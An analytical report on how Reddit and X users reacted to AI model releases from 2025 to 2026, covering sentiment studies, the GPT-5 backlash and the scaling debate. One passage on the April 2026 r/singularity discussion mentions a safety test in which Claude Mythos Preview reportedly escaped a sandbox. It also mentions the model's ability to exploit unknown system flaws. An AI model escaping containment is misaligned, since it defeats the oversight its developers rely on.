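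The number was a figure of speech, and Altman was addressing people on X, but r/singularity's members could easily have seen the same rumours. The next model due was o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, which would have disappointed anyone expecting superintelligence. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, recalls that forecasts of AGI arriving soon swept the AI world in early 2025, so Altman's post apparently did little to stop them.

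### DeepSeek R1

On the day of Altman's post, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run on their own hardware. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts about DeepSeek's models on the product forums in the 25 days before the release and the 25 days after it. The share of positive posts fell by 8.1 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 16.0 points, which the researchers call the largest adverse shift in their analysis. The number of posts grew from 119 to 2,253.

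With only 119 posts in the "before" window, chance is an obvious suspect. If about 40% of those posts were negative, which is close to the average across the whole study, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 119) ≈ 0.088, or about 9 percentage points

The margin of error for the 2,253 later posts is only about 2 points, but combining it with the margin for the earlier posts still gives about 9 points. The 16-point rise in negative posts is well beyond that. The 8.1-point fall in positive posts is less certain, although it was statistically significant at the 5% level in the researchers' test. These calculations treat every post as independent, but the same people post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

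Ruling out chance does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the mix of people posting had changed. If the earlier posters had kept writing at the same rate, they would have produced about 119 of the 2,253 later posts, or 5%. If 40% of those posts were still negative and 57% of the newcomers' posts were negative, the overall negative share would rise to 56% without any of the original posters thinking less of DeepSeek.

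Many of the complaints were about getting R1 to work at all. The share of posts about missing or disappointing features rose by 14.9 percentage points, and the ones the researchers read often described errors, downtime and failed attempts to get access. DeepSeek's service could not cope with the demand. Other users objected to censorship, because the model refused politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers to them.

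Praise for the engineering grew at the same time. Posts comparing R1 with other models rose by 11.2 pp and had the highest positive share of any theme that grew. In them, users praised R1's technical ability, its low price for the performance and its challenge to OpenAI. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, called DeepSeek's engineers "absolute geniuses". Another thought the model was impressive work but got one error after another. Under the study's rules, a post with both praise and criticism is labelled by its main or current stance, so a post like that could easily count as negative even though the complaint is about access to the model rather than its quality.

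Katta (2025), in *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit*, found much more positive sentiment in 10,733 Reddit comments about ChatGPT and DeepSeek, most of them from the first quarter of 2025: 54% were positive and 25.8% negative. This does not contradict the other study, because Katta chose the threads by hand and combined comments on both companies. The scores also came from VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a comment, whatever they refer to. One of the most common words in the sample was "like", which VADER counts as positive even in phrases such as "models like DeepSeek".

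## GPT-5 and the releases around it, February 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI released Orion, the model at the centre of the wall dispute, as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Insiders had described it as a letdown, but the positive share of posts about OpenAI's models then rose by 3.5 percentage points on the product forums that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied. Some of that rise may be due to the hugely popular image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT four weeks later.

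The releases below all shifted opinion on those forums by a statistically significant amount. Others, such as Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, hardly moved it.

| Release (2025) | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (pp) | Change in negative share (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5, February | 5,019 | 6,770 | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5, March | 1,805 | 4,130 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
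| Claude 4, May | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1, August | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5, August | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4.5, September | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.1, November | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3.0, November | 4,704 | 3,689 | +3.5 | −1.9 |

Claude 4 had the best reception of all 35 releases in the study. Anthropic launched it alongside the general release of Claude Code, previously a limited preview, which lets the model write, run and correct software in a programmer's own files. One user described turning a 20,000-line specification into a working software kit, a job they would have refused a year earlier. Complaints about prices and usage limits still rose by 3.1 points.

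Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the good reception mainly to Claude Code, which they found in 13 of 100 sampled posts from before the release and 64 of 100 from after it. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the later posts came from the themes that had grown most, and several of those were about coding. The number of posts also tripled, so some of the improvement may have come from programmers who had not posted about Claude before.

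Opinion of Anthropic worsened after Claude 4.1 because users complained about new weekly usage limits and about a fault, which Anthropic acknowledged, that degraded the model's answers in late August. These complaints had little to do with the pace of AI progress.

Gemini 2.5's lift lasted only several weeks. Google replaced the model with a new version on 6 May, six weeks after the launch, and some users found the new version worse at everything except coding. Others lost free access they had got used to. Google's long window also includes its developer conference later that month, so some of the praise in it was for a new video generator.

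### Three complaints about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, people had been using the name to speculate about the next generation of AI ever since GPT-4. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for easy questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI removed ChatGPT's menu for choosing a model, along with GPT-4o.

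Many people complained that GPT-5 improved on earlier models by less than they had hoped. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an AI researcher called it a "disappointment relative to what people were expecting", though it would be better than its predecessors. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking to >1B users worldwide* (AI News, 2025). That was about three times the released o3's score but well below xAI's Grok 4, which scored 15.9%. The launch presentation also hurt GPT-5's reception, because one of its charts showed a score of 52.8% as higher than one of 69.1%.

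The router caused a separate problem. Altman admitted the next day that it had been down for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even a working router could send a hard question to the weaker model. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, reported that it misrouted one such problem about two-thirds of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that it was often unclear which model a reviewer had used.

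Other users wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled r/ChatGPT almost immediately, some about disrupted workflows and others about losing a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within a day, Altman promised to let paying subscribers use the old model again.

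The 10.3-point rise in negative posts was the largest for any OpenAI release since GPT-3.5. The share of posts making each of the three complaints rose, by 8.8 points for disappointment relative to the hype, 5.9 for inconsistent behaviour, and 6.8 for removed features. These figures cannot be added together because one post can contain several complaints.

The 8.8-point figure probably overstates the change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested it with a method they reserved for comparisons with fewer than five posts in some category, so fewer than five of the 7,588 posts before GPT-5 can have been classified as disappointed by hype. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's customers complained about hype so rarely. As with the GPT-4o figure, similar complaints had more likely been counted under other categories, such as "Feature Expectation Gap", which fell by 4.1 points.

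Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1 in November. The share of negative posts fell by 4.3 percentage points, which reverses about 40% of the earlier rise if opinion held steady in the few days between the two windows. Much of the improvement came from fewer posts repeating old complaints. Posts about removed features, for example, fell by 9.2 points, though one remaining critic wrote that the "soul of 4o is still gone". Some users may have accepted the new models and others may have left, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

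### The longer trends

Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%. The positive share hardly changed, so negative posts mostly replaced neutral ones. OpenAI's models became much more capable over the same period, so the negative share is a poor measure of capability.

Anthropic's trend went the other way, with the negative share falling from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. From the week of 20 October 2025, positive posts outnumbered negative ones. The 49% figure is uncertain, because the forums then produced only about a dozen usable posts a week about Claude. A trend line through all the weeks shows a fall of 14 points instead of 22. The people posting had probably also changed, from a few early adopters to thousands of users, many of them programmers.

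### What r/singularity made of GPT-5

Most of this evidence comes from outside r/singularity. r/ChatGPT supplied 86% of the posts about OpenAI's models in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' study, and the revolt Platformer reported was also there. Shang and Liu's result is pooled, so r/singularity's view can't be separated from it.

It therefore remains unclear whether r/singularity mainly blamed the product or decided that AI progress had stalled. By 24 August the forum was also discussing other subjects. *Night AI Roundup (08/24)* (2025), an automated summary of AI subreddits, listed an r/singularity thread about the first person with a Neuralink brain implant first among popular discussions. But the summary covered only twelve hours, and one popular thread about Neuralink doesn't show that members had stopped arguing about GPT-5.

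Some well-known researchers on X did say that scaling was reaching its limit. François Fleuret wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end" for the whole field. Jeremy Howard suggested that the era of the scaling "law" was closing, according to AI News' *Special RL is all you need?*. Members of r/singularity may have agreed, but these posts aren't evidence that they did.

On the prediction market Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour, as Marcus reported. No forum study could measure a reaction that fast. The fall was too quick to have had much to do with people missing GPT-4o, so traders were responding mainly to the launch itself.

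Traders were betting on which company would have the best model, a narrower question than whether AI was still improving. A bet on a model that scores slightly below its best rival loses entirely, however much the model improves on its predecessor. If traders expect OpenAI to score 90 and Google 85, and OpenAI then scores 84, OpenAI's odds collapse even if its previous model scored 60. The 61-point fall in OpenAI's odds is good evidence that traders had expected it to take a clear lead, but it doesn't measure how far AI had advanced.

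### Did GPT-5 show a slowdown?

Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, acknowledged "good progress on many fronts" but argued that GPT-5 was not a giant leap after nearly three years and over half a trillion dollars of spending across the field. He had long predicted that scaling alone would not lead to AGI, and GPT-5 was the model many believers in scaling had been waiting for. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compared pretraining to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. He thought the industry had turned to souping up old cars once building better ones stopped working.

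Mowshowitz replied in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that OpenAI had botched the launch of a good set of models. He argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was only months old, and treating the small difference as all the progress since GPT-4. ARC-AGI-1 scores illustrate his point. GPT-5 scored 65.7%, 61 points above GPT-4o, but the released version of o3 had already gained 48 of those points.

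GPT-5 may not have been a real test of scaling. The research group Epoch AI suggested that it broke the pattern of training each generation with about 100 times more computing power, according to AI News. Altman said that OpenAI was short of chips and had chosen to make a model that was cheap to run instead of another giant one. If so, GPT-5's modest gains are weak evidence of what a giant model would have achieved. A defender of Marcus could answer that OpenAI might have chosen differently if GPT-4.5, a giant model, had turned out better. That reply is reasonable, but it supports only the claim about pretraining, not the claim of a general halt.

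The 2026 results rule out a general halt in AI progress. GPT-5 solved 8.3% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

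The 30-point difference between the setups matters when comparing models, since a rival tested on the standard setup would look worse than it is. It has much less bearing on the argument about a slowdown, because even 70.3% is a very large improvement in eight months.

Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling up pretraining is not enough, is harder to test. Latent Space reported that OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and other post-training, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. But anyone who took the disappointment of August 2025 as a sign that progress would stagnate was badly wrong within about a year.

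### r/singularity in 2026

A daily digest of r/singularity provides dated links to the forum's threads for a few weeks of spring 2026. *r/singularity 24h High-Signal Summary* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview dominated discussion on 8 April, the day after Anthropic published its safety report on the model. One thread collected the benchmark scores. Others discussed the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and a safety test in which it reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

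This time there was a real jump in performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. But Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so most members were reacting to the company's account of it, much as in 2024, when they could only watch Sora's clips. The digest is good evidence that Mythos got the forum's attention, but it omits vote counts and replies, so it is much weaker evidence of whether members were delighted or frightened.

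Three days later, according to the digest of 11 April, many users discussed a thread that read "damn, Meta is back". Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had come fourth on an index that combines several benchmarks. Fourth place would probably have counted as a failure for OpenAI, but expectations for Meta were low because its previous big release, Llama 4, had gone so badly that Howard used it as shorthand for disappointment when GPT-5 came out.

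On quieter days, members discussed many subjects besides new models. The digest of 12 April reported no major release and listed threads on robots, brain implants and how people would get an income in an economy run by superintelligence. The Lurk Report, reviewing a month that spring, counted 26 posts about robots, with a total of more than 48,000 upvotes. A robot that beat the human record for a half-marathon drew the biggest reaction. One commenter, unimpressed by a robot's acrobatics, asked to see it "doing laundry and folding clothes".

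The arguments about jobs had also moved from whether AI could do the work to who would own the AI. One commenter thought a universal basic income would be "insufficient if 20 people owned everything". The Lurk Report interprets all this as a shift in discussion from what AI can do to what happens when people use it. Its examples fit that interpretation, but the report gives no comparable count for an earlier month, so the size of the shift is unknown.

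In June a member of r/singularity, whom PulseAugur identifies as Lost_Needleworker896, asked whether the "highs" of new model releases were over. The member remembered being in awe of earlier releases, including o1. PulseAugur's *AI model release excitement wanes as advancements become incremental* copied the opening of the post and linked to the original. Its headline describes a general trend, but its only source is this one thread.

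The feeling is easy to explain without a slowdown. If a company's models gain 60 points in a year, each release brings an average of 30 points if there are two, but only 6 if there are ten, so none of the ten feels major. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2023 also can't repeat that first experience, however good later models are.

r/singularity's reactions to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are not documented well enough to say whether those releases brought the highs back. Latent Space's account of the GPT-6 launch relied on posts from X.

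### Release rumours on X

Excitement about a model often starts before its release, and by August 2026 much of it began on X. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* calls X the "de facto AI town square" and traces how a rumour spreads there. An account called "leo", with 34,000 followers, posts a leak. "Chubby", with more than 130,000, passes it on, and then investors, writers and company heads add their guesses. Some people waiting for OpenAI's next Astra model used numerology to predict its release date.

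Axios does not compare X with Reddit, so its article can't show that r/singularity used to be first and no longer is. Earlier episodes suggest that it often wasn't first. The 2023 "AGI achieved internally" rumour was on X before Altman repeated it on r/singularity, and the January 2025 speculation also spread on X.

r/singularity can still show which rumours catch on. The digest of 30 March 2026 reports that the forum's most active thread about AI capabilities concerned an unconfirmed "architectural breakthrough" at Anthropic. The thread credited the claim to Andrew Curran, who posts AI news on X. Anthropic published its report on Mythos eight days later, so r/singularity was excited before the announcement, but it had apparently got the rumour from X.
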